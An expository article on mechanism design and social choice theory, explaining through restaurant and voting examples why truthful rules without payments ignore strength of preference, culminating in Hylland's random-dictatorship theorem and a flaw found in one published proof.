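# Why strength of preference cannot be elicited truthfully without payments

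## How exaggeration pays when reports are free

When a group must choose one option, its members usually disagree about which is best and differ in how much the choice matters to them. An ordinary election records only which option each person prefers, so a voter who slightly prefers one candidate counts as much as a voter who dreads the other. Strength of preference could be included by asking everyone how strongly they feel, adding up the answers and choosing the option with the highest total. But people who expect a stronger answer to count for more have a motive to exaggerate, and if answers are free there is little to stop them.

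The problem belongs to social choice theory, the study of combining individual preferences into a group decision, and to mechanism design, the study of rules for self-interested people with private information. An early version concerned public goods such as clean air, which everybody enjoys whoever pays. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 that each person has a selfish interest in sending "false signals" about how much they want such a good. According to *Mechanism Design Theory*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the 2007 economics prize, economists generally shared his pessimism until the early 1970s, when two of them found a system of payments that makes honesty each person's best strategy. The pessimism has held up much better where payments are ruled out. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that with three or more options, a rule that always rewards honest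 ratings and respects unanimous first choices must draw one person at random and follow that person's favourite.

### What the numbers in a report mean

A decision rule turns everyone's reports into an option or a lottery over options, which is a set of probabilities, one for each option, that add up to one. For example, a coin flip between two restaurants is a lottery that gives each a probability of one half. An ordinal report gives only the order in which a person ranks the options, such as Italian first, English second and Chinese third. A cardinal report shows how much the person values each option, for example with the scores 1, 0.4 and 0. Someone with the scores 1, 0.9 and 0 would submit the same ordinal report, even though they value the English restaurant nearly as much as the Italian one.

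A score of 0.4 can be reported honestly only if it has a defined meaning. Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, consider two ways to define strength of preference. It could be the amount of money a person would pay to get one outcome rather than another, or the risks the person would take to get it. They use the second definition, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a person can choose between the English restaurant for certain and a gamble that gives the Italian one with probability *p* and the Chinese one otherwise. The person takes the gamble if *p* is close to 1 and refuses it if *p* is close to 0. The person is indifferent at some value in between, and that value is their utility for the English restaurant, on a scale where the favourite is 1 and the least liked option is 0. A score of 0.4 therefore means that the compromise is worth exactly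 as much as a 40% chance of the favourite and a 60% chance of the worst. The utility of any lottery is the average of its options' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Intensity, in this sense, is the size of the gaps between a person's utilities.

Choices between gambles do not determine the units in which a person's utility is measured. A person with utilities of 70, 40 and 20 accepts and refuses the same gambles as a person with utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0, so a rule can rescale everybody's figures by subtracting the lowest and dividing by the distance from lowest to highest: (40 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.4. Some such rescaling is hard to avoid when people don't pay for their reports. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) gives the reason: anyone can double all their figures without penalty, so doubling them should not bring more influence. Without the rescaling,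 the option with the highest total would be the one favoured by whoever wrote down the largest numbers.

Rescaling discards information about how strongly people feel, which is easiest to see when there are only two options. Suppose 51 people slightly prefer one option and 49 people passionately prefer the other. After rescaling, every ballot gives 1 to the voter's favourite and 0 to the other option, so the option with 51 supporters wins, as it would under majority vote. No gamble between the two options could have revealed the difference in passion, because everyone wants the highest probability of their favourite. Gambles can reveal intensity only when there is a third option, because a person can then say how far the middle one lies from the top and from the bottom.

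Two requirements on decision rules recur throughout the subject. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, where gaining means getting a lottery with higher expected utility according to one's true utilities. A rule satisfies unanimity if it is certain to choose any option that everyone ranks first. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) that expected utility matters even when voters submit only rankings, because once chance affects the result, whether a false ranking benefits a voter depends on how that voter feels about gambles.

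### Two people and a compromise

The smallest case in which intensity matters has two people and three options. Börgers and Postl introduce it as a couple choosing a restaurant. One ranks the Italian restaurant (*a*) first, the English one (*b*) second and the Chinese one (*c*) third, and the other has the opposite ranking. Both know these rankings, but neither knows how good a compromise the other thinks *b* would be.

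Person 1 values *a*, *b* and *c* at 1, *x* and 0, and person 2 values them at 0, *y* and 1. The rule adds up the reported scores, chooses the option with the highest total and breaks ties at random. Options *a* and *c* each total 1 and *b* totals *x* + *y*, so *b* wins when *x* + *y* exceeds 1. When *x* + *y* is less than 1, a coin flip decides between *a* and *c*. If both people report honestly, this rule maximizes their combined utility, because any lottery between *a* and *c* is also worth 1 in total.

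Now let *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0.7. If both people report honestly, *b* gets a total of 1.1 and wins, and person 1 gets 0.4. If person 1 instead reports 0.2 for *b*, its total drops to 0.9 and a coin flip between *a* and *c* decides the outcome. The coin flip is worth 0.5 to person 1, who gains 0.1, while person 2 is worse off.

With *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.3, person 1 has the opposite incentive, to overstate the value of *b*. Honest reports total 0.9 and lead to the coin flip, which is worth 0.5 to each person. Person 1 would rather have *b* for certain, which is worth 0.6 to them, and gets it by scoring *b* at 0.8.

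The table follows both cases through to the point where each person reports whatever serves them best.

| True *x*, *y* | Reported scores for *b* | Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.7 (both honest) | *b* | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 0.4, 0.7 | 0, 0.7 | coin flip, *a* or *c* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.4, 0.7 | 0, 1 | each option with probability 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
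| 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 (both honest) | coin flip, *a* or *c* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3 | 1, 0.3 | *b* | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.6, 0.3 | 1, 0 | each option with probability 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.97 |

In general, the best report is a score of 0 or 1. Let *r* be the score that person 1 reports for *b*, and *s* the score that person 2 reports. Person 1 gets *x* if *r* + *s* is above 1, 1/2 if it is below 1, and (1 + *x*)/3 if it equals 1, since all three options then tie. The value (1 + *x*)/3 lies between 1/2 and *x*. If *x* is below 1/2, person 1 therefore likes the coin flip best, the three-way tie next and *b* least. Lowering *r* can only move the result toward the coin flip, whatever *s* is, so person 1 does best to report 0. If *x* is above 1/2, the order is reversed, and person 1 does best to report 1. The same reasoning applies to person 2.

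Person 1 can work this out without knowing anything about person 2. Economists call a choice that is best whatever the others do a dominant strategy, and here the dominant strategy is nearly always a misreport. Whether person 1 overstates or understates their preference depends on what happens if the compromise fails. Gibbard had argued that it makes no sense to ask whether people can manipulate a scheme that allows ties until we say how ties are broken, and the example supports his point. If ties went to *a* instead of being decided by a coin toss, person 1 would report 0 for *b* however much they liked it. The total for *b* could then never exceed 1, so *a* would always win.

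Exaggeration keeps the couple from telling one middling case from another. They report 0 and 1 both when *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0.7 and when *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0.55, though the compromise is better for them in the first case and the coin flip is better in the second. The size of the loss depends on how the true values vary. If *x* and *y* are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, honest reports would give the couple a combined utility of about 1.167 on average, while extreme reports give 1.125 and a coin flip between *a* and *c* gives 1. So exaggeration loses a quarter of what the compromise could have added. Voters in large electorates who score candidates and elect the one with the highest total have the same incentive to give extreme scores.

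A designer could build the exaggeration into the rule by rounding *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 before adding them. The rule would then be strategy-proof, meaning nobody could gain by lying, because it already exaggerates each report as that person would have. This is an instance of the revelation principle, by which any result that people reach in equilibrium under some rule can also be reached under a rule that makes honesty optimal. The rounding rule responds slightly to intensity, through one yes-or-no fact about each person. This is possible because the two preference orders are fixed in advance, whereas Hylland's theorem covers rules that must handle any preferences.

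### What a charge would change

Money helps because a charge can remove the gain from a false claim. Suppose a project would cost the other members of a group 20 in total, and one person would gain 30 from it. The rule compares the claims, approves the project because 30 exceeds 20, and charges that person 20, the loss to everyone else. The person ends up 10 ahead. Claiming 1,000 would make no difference, since the charge depends only on the figures the others gave, and claiming 15 would stop the project and lose the person that 10. If the person's true gain were 15, an honest claim would stop the project and they would pay nothing. Claiming 30 would get the project approved, but they would pay 20 for a gain of 15 and end up 5 worse off.

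A payment that depends on the reports, like this charge, is called a transfer. William Vickrey described the principle in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked it out for group decisions in the early 1970s. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) explains it with three voters. Two would pay $30 and $40 for option A, and the third would pay $60 for option B, so A wins by $70 to $60. The $30 voter pays $20, because without that vote B would have won by $60 to $40. For the same reason, the $40 voter pays $30. The loser pays nothing. If the loser had claimed that B was worth $100, B would have won, but the loser would have paid $70 for something worth $60.

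The scheme requires that the value people put on the options not depend on how much money the charges leave them. The money collected must also go to outsiders or be wasted, because voters who expected a share would adjust their reports to increase it. Tideman and Tullock thought this distortion negligible with more than a hundred or so voters.

### Why payments are often unavailable

In many decisions, people cannot or do not want to charge each other. Schummer and Vohra (2007), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, cite political decisions and organ donation, where patients and their relatives may arrange exchanges but the law forbids monetary compensation. Börgers and Postl mention that spouses rarely pay each other to settle a conflict and that voters do not pay when they cast their ballots. Some of this is custom, and people hold to it firmly. Tideman had groups of 10 to 60 people use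 the payment scheme, and Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, reports that many of them liked that it took intensity into account, while others strongly resisted the departure from one person, one vote.

The scheme also fails to protect rights. If a town wants to pull down somebody's house to make a park, and the neighbours' reported gains exceed the occupant's reported loss, the scheme takes the house. It cannot fully compensate the occupant either, because people who were promised compensation for whatever loss they reported would have a reason to exaggerate it. Tideman and Tullock recognized both problems and expected that people using the scheme would want constitutional limits on which proposals could come to a vote.

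The most general objection is that a bid in money reflects both how much a person cares and how much money the person has. If two patients want the same early date for an operation, and one offers 5,000 and the other 500, the one who offers 500 may be in far worse pain and making a far greater sacrifice. The charge would still keep both of them honest about what they would pay, but that is the wrong quantity if the hospital means to go by need. Tideman and Tullock accordingly claim that their process is efficient for a given distribution of wealth.

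### Whose units?

Even honest reports would not show whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's. The score of 0.4 compares the English restaurant with a person's own best and worst options, but it doesn't show how far apart those two are. Somebody who hardly cares where to eat and somebody whom the Chinese restaurant would make ill can both truthfully report 1, 0.4 and 0. Adding up rescaled scores gives everyone's distance from worst to best the same weight. Börgers and Smith (2011), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules*, call the resulting sum "relative utilitarian" welfare. One can defend it as a way of giving people equal weight, but no gamble could confirm that choice of weights. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who looked for reasonable ways to combine individual utilities into one group utility, also arrived at a formula that requires somebody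 to compare preferences across people, and he discussed who that should be.

Two people can also agree on a common scale by convention. In *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026), the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus choose a lottery over policies without comparing their utilities. Each rates a proposed lottery by the probability that a lottery drawn at random from a shared distribution would be no better for him, and the compromise is the proposal whose lower rating is highest. The ratings are in common units because both are probabilities under the same distribution. But computing them still requires knowing which gambles each consul would accept, and Caesar may have reasons to misreport his.

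## From ranked ballots to Hylland's theorem, 1973 to 1980

In the restaurant example, each person can work out their best report in advance, though it is usually dishonest. Voters in most elections cannot do this, because the most effective ballot depends on how the others vote. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in papers of 1973 and 1975, that nearly every way of choosing among three or more options has this problem.

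The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that collect a ranking from each voter and choose one option without using chance. As Gibbard later restated it, at least one of three things is true of any such rule: some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or no more than two options can ever win. A rule with such a fixed voter is a dictatorship, and it is truthful because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot matters. A majority vote between two options is also truthful, since a false ballot can only help the option the voter likes less.

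### Ballots that are not rankings

Gibbard's 1973 paper went beyond ranked ballots by introducing the game form, which Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, describes as a game without any information about the players' preferences. A game form specifies which messages each participant may send and which outcome follows from each combination of messages. The messages can be rankings, scores, a hundred points to spread over the options, or anything else. Gibbard called a game form straightforward if every participant has a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences. He proved that a straightforward game form with three or more possible outcomes must be dictatorial.

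This version of the theorem applies whatever voters mean by the marks on their ballots, so a score of 0.4 need not be an honest report of how strongly someone prefers an option. It therefore also covers rules under which everyone exaggerates in a predictable way, and redesigning the ballot cannot avoid the result.

Score voting, in which the option with the highest total score wins, illustrates the problem. Suppose a voter values *a*, *b* and *c* at 1, 0.6 and 0. If the two other voters' ballots are (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 0.2), *b* leads *a* by 1.5 to 1, and the voter can make *a* win only by scoring *b* below 0.5. If their ballots are (0, 1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0, 1), *c* leads *b* by 1.9 to 1, and the voter can keep *c* from winning only by scoring *b* above 0.9. No single ballot works in both cases, so the voter has to guess how the others will vote. The couple did not have to guess, because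 their rankings were fixed in advance and a coin could settle the outcome.

### Why intensity has no effect without chance

A rule could still collect cardinal reports, but if it is truthful and uses no chance, the extra detail cannot affect the result. Suppose everyone else's reports are fixed, and one person can send either of two reports that imply the same ranking, such as utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*, or 1, 0.1 and 0. Suppose also that the first report makes *b* win and the second makes *a* win. Someone whose true utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0 prefers *a* to *b*, and can get *a* by claiming that *b* is worth only 0.1. If the outcomes were reversed, someone whose true utility for *b* was 0.1 would claim 0.9. Any two people with the same ranking agree about which of two options is better, so whoever gets the worse one has a reason to send the other's report. A truthful rule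 without chance must therefore choose the same option for both reports.

Repeating this step for each person in turn shows that the outcome depends only on the rankings. The rule is therefore effectively a ranked-ballot rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it has either a dictator or at most two possible winners.

The argument requires the person to prefer one of the two outcomes. If a dictator has two equally good favourites, the rule could choose between them according to whether the dictator's score for a third option exceeds 0.5. Such a rule, though contrived, would respond to a cardinal report without giving anyone a reason to lie.

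### Voting with chance

The argument no longer holds when the outcome can be a lottery, because two people with the same ranking may prefer different lotteries. As in the restaurant example, someone who values *b* at 0.9 prefers it to a coin flip between *a* and *c*, while someone who values it at 0.1 prefers the coin flip. If a rule gave each of them what they prefer, neither would want to submit the other's report. So a truthful rule that uses lotteries might be able to respond to strength of preference.

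Gibbard's 1977 paper studied voting rules that use chance, but only those with ranked ballots without ties. These rules turn the voters' rankings into a lottery over the options. Gibbard counted such a rule as strategy-proof only if a false ranking never helps a voter under any utilities that fit the true ranking.

He described some rules that pass this test and called them unattractive. One is to draw a ballot at random and choose the option at the top of it. Another is to draw two options at random and decide between them by majority, using the ballots. The second rule is truthful because a false ranking can change the result only if the voter has reversed the order of the two options drawn, and then it helps the one the voter likes less. But with ten options, any given option is drawn only one time in five, so an option that everybody ranks first loses four times out of five.

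Gibbard's theorem shows that no strategy-proof rule of this kind does much better. Each is a mixture of simpler rules, meaning that it picks one of them at random, with probabilities fixed beforehand, and follows it. In Gibbard's terms, each simpler rule is either unilateral, depending on only one voter's ballot, or duple, able to choose only between two fixed options. A unilateral rule need not choose the voter's favourite. The economist Richard Zeckhauser had suggested giving every voter several ballots for their first choice, fewer for their second and fewer still for their third, then drawing one ballot from the pile. This is a strategy-proof mixture of unilateral rules.

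The theorem is so restrictive because the rule must deter lying by voters whose utilities it cannot observe. Suppose that a voter ranks *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in that order, and that swapping *a* and *b* on the ballot would raise their combined probability from 0.5 to 0.6. A voter with utilities of 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0 would make the swap, because the honest ballot is worth at most 0.505 to them and the false one at least 0.594. Under a strategy-proof rule, reordering the options at the top of a ballot therefore cannot change their combined probability, however many options the top includes. This means that swapping two neighbours on a ballot can only shift probability between them, and never away from the one that moves up. Gibbard then proved that the size of each shift is the sum of two parts. One depends only on that voter's own ranking, and the other only on how the voters order the two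 options. The first part produces the unilateral rules in the mixture, and the second produces the duple ones.

Most of these rules fail a further condition, that an option must have probability zero whenever everyone ranks some other option above it. With three or more options, the mixture cannot include a duple rule, since everyone might prefer a third option to both of the two it allows. Any unilateral rule in the mixture can choose only its voter's favourite. If that voter prefers *x* to *y*, everyone else might as well, in which case *y* must have probability zero. Since the rule depends only on that voter's ballot, it must then give *y* probability zero whatever the others prefer. The rule as a whole is therefore a mixture of dictatorships, a result that Gibbard credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, point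 out that unanimity, a much weaker condition, is enough for the same conclusion.

Such a mixture is a random dictatorship, a rule that draws one person with fixed probabilities and chooses that person's favourite. If 100 people have equal chances, and 60 of them like *a* best, 30 like *b* best and 10 like *c* best, the three options win with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. The probabilities of being drawn can differ from person to person, but they cannot depend on what anyone reports. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) note in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that only one random dictatorship treats all voters equally, the one that gives them all the same chance.

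A random dictatorship never chooses an option that everyone likes less than some other, but it can choose a lottery that everyone likes less than some other lottery. Take the couple again, with *a* as person 1's favourite and *c* as person 2's, and let the draw select person 1 with probability 0.3 and person 2 with probability 0.7. Each person's worst option is the other's favourite, so the draw is worth 0.3 to person 1 and 0.7 to person 2. If they value *b* at 0.4 and 0.8, both would rather have *b* for certain. Gibbard showed that a similar case exists whenever more than one person has a chance of being the dictator, so equal chances, which may seem a fair way out of the 1973 theorem, do not avoid the problem. A strategy-proof rule for three or more options that always avoids this kind of waste must be an ordinary dictatorship, in which the same person always decides.

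### Would reading utilities help?

Those results left open what could happen if people reported their utilities. A ranked-ballot rule has to give the same lottery to everyone who submits the same ranking, and that lottery has to suit them all, whereas a rule that collects utilities can give them different lotteries. Dutta and colleagues explain that this loosens the constraints. Under a strategy-proof rule for rankings, swapping two neighbouring options affects only the probabilities of those two. When a rule uses cardinal reports, a change in one person's score for a single option could in principle alter the probability of every option. For example, a higher score for *b* could take probability from both *a* and *c*, even if the ranking stays the same.

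Two earlier results had gone part of the way. Zeckhauser argued in 1973 that no voting system that relies on self-interested ballots, ranked or not, can guarantee an outcome that is both efficient and, in his special sense, non-dictatorial. An outcome is efficient if there is no other lottery that everyone prefers. With two voters, it is dictatorial in his sense if it is one voter's first choice and the other's last. Ruling out such outcomes is a much stronger condition than having no dictator, as Gibbard observed, and a rule that sometimes produces them may still be worth having.

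The other result is in Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), which returned to messages of any kind and allowed the outcome to be a lottery. People could have any utilities, but each person had only finitely many messages to choose from. The straightforward game forms are again mixtures of unilateral and duple ones. The result covers ballots with whole-number scores from 0 to 10, but not reports of exact utilities, which can be any number between 0 and 1.

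### Hylland's theorem

Hylland removed the limit, as the phrase "infinite sets of strategies" in the title of his 1980 paper indicates. He never published the paper, but other economists have since restated and proved its main result. In Dutta and colleagues' version, a finite group chooses from a finite list of at least three options. Each person reports a utility for every option, giving 1 to a single favourite and 0 to the worst, with ties allowed below the favourite. The theorem is that a decision rule covering every possible combination of such reports is strategy-proof and satisfies unanimity if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

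In symbols, there are fixed weights β₁, β₂, …, βₙ, one for each of the *n* people, none of them negative and all adding up to 1. The probability of any option *a* is

p(*a*) = the sum of βᵢ over every person *i* whose favourite is *a*.

This formula uses the reported utilities only to identify each person's favorite option. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 therefore have the same effect as 1, 0.1 and 0, or as 1, 0 and 0.9, which reverses the order of the second and third options. A truthful rule without chance has to ignore intensity, and a truthful rule that uses chance and satisfies unanimity also has to ignore everything below first place.

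It is easy to check that a random dictatorship satisfies both conditions. Proving that nothing else does is harder and takes several pages.

### What each assumption does

With only two options, majority vote is strategy-proof, satisfies unanimity and is not a random dictatorship. The theorem therefore needs at least three.

The theorem also requires the rule to work for every combination of utilities. The couple's rounding rule covered only opposite rankings. It chose *b* for certain when both scores for *b* rounded up to 1, which no random dictatorship would do. Suppose they keep that rule for opposite rankings and toss a coin between their favourites whenever their rankings differ in some other way. Person 1 likes *b* best, with *c* at 0.2 and *a* at 0, while person 2 likes *c* best, with *b* at 0.9 and *a* at 0. If person 1 reports honestly, they get a coin flip between *b* and *c*, which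 is worth 0.6 to them. If person 1 instead claims to like *a* best, with *b* at 0.9 and *c* at 0, the rankings look opposite, both scores for *b* round up, and *b* wins for certain, which is worth 1 to them.

The couple could change the rule so that *b* wins outright in this case. Person 2 would then get 0.9 instead of the 0.95 from the coin flip. If the rule still tossed a coin when person 2 gave *b* a low score, person 2 could bring back the coin flip by scoring *b* at 0.3. If *b* won even against a low score, person 1 would get *b* however little person 2 liked it. Each repair moves the rule closer to giving one person control.

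The theorem allows every possible combination of utilities, including those in which a second choice has a utility arbitrarily close to 1. Dutta and colleagues write that their proof relies heavily on such cases, so the theorem does not automatically cover people whose utilities come in fixed steps.

The theorem assumes that each person has a unique favourite, because a rule that picks someone's favourite is incomplete if they have two. Suppose one person is dictator and a second person chooses among the dictator's favourites whenever there are several. Nobody can gain by lying, yet the second person's report sometimes matters. According to Brandl and colleagues, Hylland's paper and later work by the economist Shasikanta Nandeibam show that, when any ties are allowed, the only reasonable strategy-proof rules are weaker versions of random dictatorship.

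The best-known rule of that sort puts the people in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the list to the options they like best among those still left. Brandl and colleagues show that it can be wasteful, using an example with four people. One likes *a* and *c* equally, then *b*, then *d*, and another likes *b* and *d* equally, then *a*, then *c*. The other two have the strict rankings *a*, *d*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*. The rule gives *a* and *b* a probability of 5/12 each, and *c* and *d* a probability of 1/12 each. All four people would do better with a coin flip between *a* and *b*, whatever their exact utilities. Brandl and colleagues also prove that, with at least four people and four options, every rule that extends equal-chance random dictatorship to ties and treats people and options alike is sometimes wasteful in this way, sometimes gives someone a reason to lie, or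 both.

Unanimity excludes many rules, even though it seems the mildest of the conditions and doesn't apply when only 999 people out of 1,000 agree. It excludes a lottery that ignores everyone's reports, and also Zeckhauser's scheme of extra ballots for second choices. If each person has two ballots for their first choice and one for their second, an option that everyone ranks first still loses a third of the time. Without unanimity, truthful rules can respond to intensity. For example, *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers* describes a rule that lets one fixed person choose from a fixed set of lotteries.

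Strategy-proofness is the most demanding condition. A rule fails it if one person could gain even slightly by misreporting in a single unlikely situation. Börgers and Smith distinguish two reasons for requiring it. First, groups often adopt a voting rule long before they know what they will use it for, so its design should not depend on guesses about what voters will believe about each other. Second, an outsider should be able to predict each voter's choice without knowing those beliefs. They find the first reason more convincing. A designer who accepts only that reason can consider more rules, because voters may act on their beliefs as long as the designer assumes nothing about them.

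### A second choice that everyone shares

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the drawback of random dictatorship with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them rank the remaining option second. A random dictatorship never chooses that option, whatever weights it gives the voters, because it is nobody's favourite. By Hylland's theorem, the same is true of every strategy-proof rule that satisfies unanimity, even one that collects exact utilities.

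Suppose every voter values the shared option at 0.9 and the other voters' favourites at 0. If all voters are equally likely to be drawn, each gets their favourite with probability 1/1,000, for an expected utility of 0.001. The shared option would give each voter 900 times as much. Unequal weights do not raise the group's combined expected utility, which is 1 whatever the weights are, compared with 900 for the shared option.

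If the voters added up their scores in this situation, nobody would gain by lying. The shared option would get 900 points and each of the others 1, so a single dishonest ballot could not change the winner. Adding up scores is not strategy-proof because a dishonest ballot can change the winner when the totals are close. The theorem still excludes the shared option here, because a strategy-proof rule must leave voters no reason to lie under any combination of reports, and it can do that only by ignoring second choices everywhere.

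If the voters valued the shared option at 0.0005 instead of 0.9, they would all prefer the random draw. A rule that used their scores could give different results in these two cases, but a random dictatorship uses the same random draw in both.

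## The proof, the error found in 2008, and coarse rating scales

Truthful rules ignore shared second choices because some voters are nearly indifferent between two options. These voters lose almost nothing by swapping the two on their ballots, so even a small advantage is enough to make them lie. Dutta and colleagues based their proof of Hylland's theorem on such voters, first for two people and then for any number. The proof they published in 2007 had an error in the step meant to show that a rule cannot favour whoever cares more.

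### The proof for two voters

Suppose the couple now use a rule that accepts any utilities, is strategy-proof and satisfies unanimity. Person 1 likes *a* best. Person 2 likes *c* best but likes *a* almost as much, with utilities of 1 for *c*, 0.99 for *a* and 0 for *b*. If person 2 claimed to like *a* best, *a* would win for certain by unanimity, which is worth 0.99 to them. An honest report must be worth at least as much, so *b* can have a probability of at most 0.01. As person 2's utility for *a* rises towards 1, the probability of *b* falls towards zero, and *a* and *c* share the rest.

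The shares settle at definite values because a truthful rule cannot lower an option's probability when a voter raises its score and changes nothing else. Suppose one voter values *b* at 0.3, another values it at 0.5, and they agree about everything else. Let L be the lottery that follows a report of 0.3, and H the one that follows a report of 0.5. Because the rule is truthful, the first voter must like L at least as much as H, and the second must like H at least as much as L. For any lottery, the second voter's expected utility is the first voter's plus 0.2 times the probability of *b*. H must therefore give *b* at least as high a probability as L does.

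The probability of *a* must settle at the same number, λ, for every set of utilities person 1 could report with *a* on top. Suppose it settled at 0.5 for one such set and at 0.6 for another. Only *a* and *c* have any probability left, and person 1 prefers *a*, so someone whose true utilities were the first set would report the second instead.

Now suppose person 1 is the one who is nearly torn, liking *c* almost as much as *a*, while person 2's report stays fixed. By the same reasoning, the probability of *a* again settles at a single number. The proof needs this number to be λ as well. The two numbers are in fact equal, but the published argument for their equality was the faulty step.

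λ is also the same for every pair of options, so it is a fixed weight for person 1. Suppose person 1 likes *b* best and *a* almost as much, and rates *c* at 0. If their favourite got a larger share against *c* when it was *a* than when it was *b*, they would claim to like *a* best. The two shares must therefore be equal, and repeating the argument for both people extends this to all pairs.

The next step deals with options that nobody ranks first. Suppose the rule gives *b* some probability even though the favourites are *a* and *c*. If both people raise their scores for *b* until it is nearly level with their favourites, its probability cannot fall. Say the rule then gives *a* 0.4, *b* 0.2 and *c* 0.4, and that λ is 0.5. Now suppose person 1 really likes *b* best, with *a* just behind and *c* at 0, while person 2 likes *c* best and *b* almost as much. If person 1 reports honestly, the rule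 picks *b* or *c* with probability 0.5 each, which is worth 0.5 to person 1. If person 1 instead claims that *a* is best and *b* just behind, the rule picks *a* or *b* with a combined probability of 0.6, which is worth almost 0.6.

A different λ would not solve the problem. To keep person 1 honest, λ must be at least the combined probability of *a* and *b*. To keep person 2 honest, 1 − λ must be at least the combined probability of *b* and *c*. Adding the two conditions counts *b* twice:

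1 ≥ p(*a*) + 2p(*b*) + p(*c*) = 1 + p(*b*).

So *b* must have probability zero.

All the probability therefore goes to the two favourites, and the split must be λ to 1 − λ even when neither person is almost indifferent between *a* and *c*. Person 1 can bring the probability of *a* as close to λ as they like by claiming to be almost indifferent, so an honest report must do at least as well. Person 2 can secure 1 − λ for *c* in the same way. These two guarantees add up to 1, so each person gets exactly their guarantee, and the rule is a random dictatorship.

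### From two voters to many

With three voters, Dutta and colleagues first require voters 1 and 2 to submit identical reports, so that the pair acts as one voter. The resulting two-voter rule still satisfies unanimity. It is strategy-proof because the pair can change its report one member at a time, and neither change can make its members better off. The two-voter result therefore implies that this rule is a random dictatorship, with a weight of, say, 0.7 for the pair and 0.3 for voter 3.

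When voters 1 and 2 report separately, voter 3's favourite still gets its 0.3. Subtracting that 0.3 and dividing the rest by 0.7 leaves a two-voter rule for voters 1 and 2, which Dutta and colleagues show is strategy-proof and unanimous. The rule must therefore divide the 0.7 between them in fixed proportions, for example 0.4 for voter 1 and 0.3 for voter 2.

Voter 3's report cannot change this division. Suppose a different report from voter 3 moved weight from voter 2 to voter 1. If voter 1 had the same favourite as voter 3, and voter 2's favourite was voter 3's worst option, voter 3 would submit that report even if it was dishonest. The same method extends the theorem from three voters to four, and so on to any number.

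### The faulty step

John Hegeman of Stanford University noticed that the argument for equal shares reverses the order of two limits without justification. Let *g*₁ be the gap between person 1's utilities for *a* and *c*, and *g*₂ the gap between person 2's utilities for *c* and *a*. The proof compares shrinking *g*₂ to zero while *g*₁ is fixed with shrinking *g*₁ to zero while *g*₂ is fixed. It assumes that both lead to the same probabilities because the two people end up nearly indifferent in both cases.

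That does not follow. Suppose the probability of *a* were *g*₁/(*g*₁ + *g*₂). If *g*₁ is 0.1 and *g*₂ is 0.001, the probability is about 0.99, and exchanging the two gaps makes it about 0.01. As both gaps shrink to zero, the probability approaches 1 if *g*₂ shrinks first and 0 if *g*₁ does. This formula isn't truthful, since each person could gain by overstating their gap. But the faulty step was supposed to exclude every rule that favours the person who cares more, including rules whose incentives are harder to see.

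In a 2008 erratum, Dutta and colleagues proved half of the claim again. They showed that person 1's favourite, *a*, cannot be more likely to be chosen when person 1 is the nearly indifferent one than when person 2 is. Otherwise, someone who cared only about *a* would pretend to be nearly indifferent.

The earlier steps do not exclude the opposite case, in which a nearly indifferent person gets a lower probability of *a* than a passionate one, because they make the probability of *b* small but not zero. Suppose person 1 values *a* at 1, *c* at 0.999 and *b* at 0, and an honest report gives *a* and *c* probabilities of 0.5 each, which is worth 0.9995. If a passionate report gave *a* a probability of 0.6 and *c* 0.4, it would be worth 0.9996, so person 1 would lie. But if the passionate report also moved a probability of 0.0002 from *c* to *b*, it would be worth only about 0.9994, and person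 1 would stay honest.

Dutta and colleagues list three assumptions, any one of which would complete the proof. The first allows tied favourites and requires that small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the probabilities. The second strengthens unanimity, so that if everyone has the same two top options, nothing else can win. The third gives probability zero to any option that everyone ranks last. In the example, this would remove *b*, and the passionate report would then benefit the person making it. At the time, Dutta and colleagues did not know whether the proof could be completed without any of these assumptions.

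### What the other proofs settle

The error affects one proof, but the theorem still holds. Hylland's own proof, the third part of his doctoral dissertation, remains unpublished. The dissertation also shows that a strategy-proof rule must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another. Nandeibam proved the random dictatorship result separately. His proof was circulating by 2004 and appeared in a journal in 2013, so the theorem does not depend on an unpublished manuscript.

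Dutta and colleagues describe the proofs by Hylland and Nandeibam as similar to each other and very different from their own. Hylland and Nandeibam both begin with the power of groups. Suppose everyone in a group likes *x* best, everyone else likes *y* best, and each remaining option is worse for everybody than *x* or worse for everybody than *y*. The probability of *x* is then the group's power, and it depends only on who is in the group, not on which options *x* and *y* are. When two groups with no members in common join, their powers add up, so a group's power is the sum of its members' weights, as in a random dictatorship.

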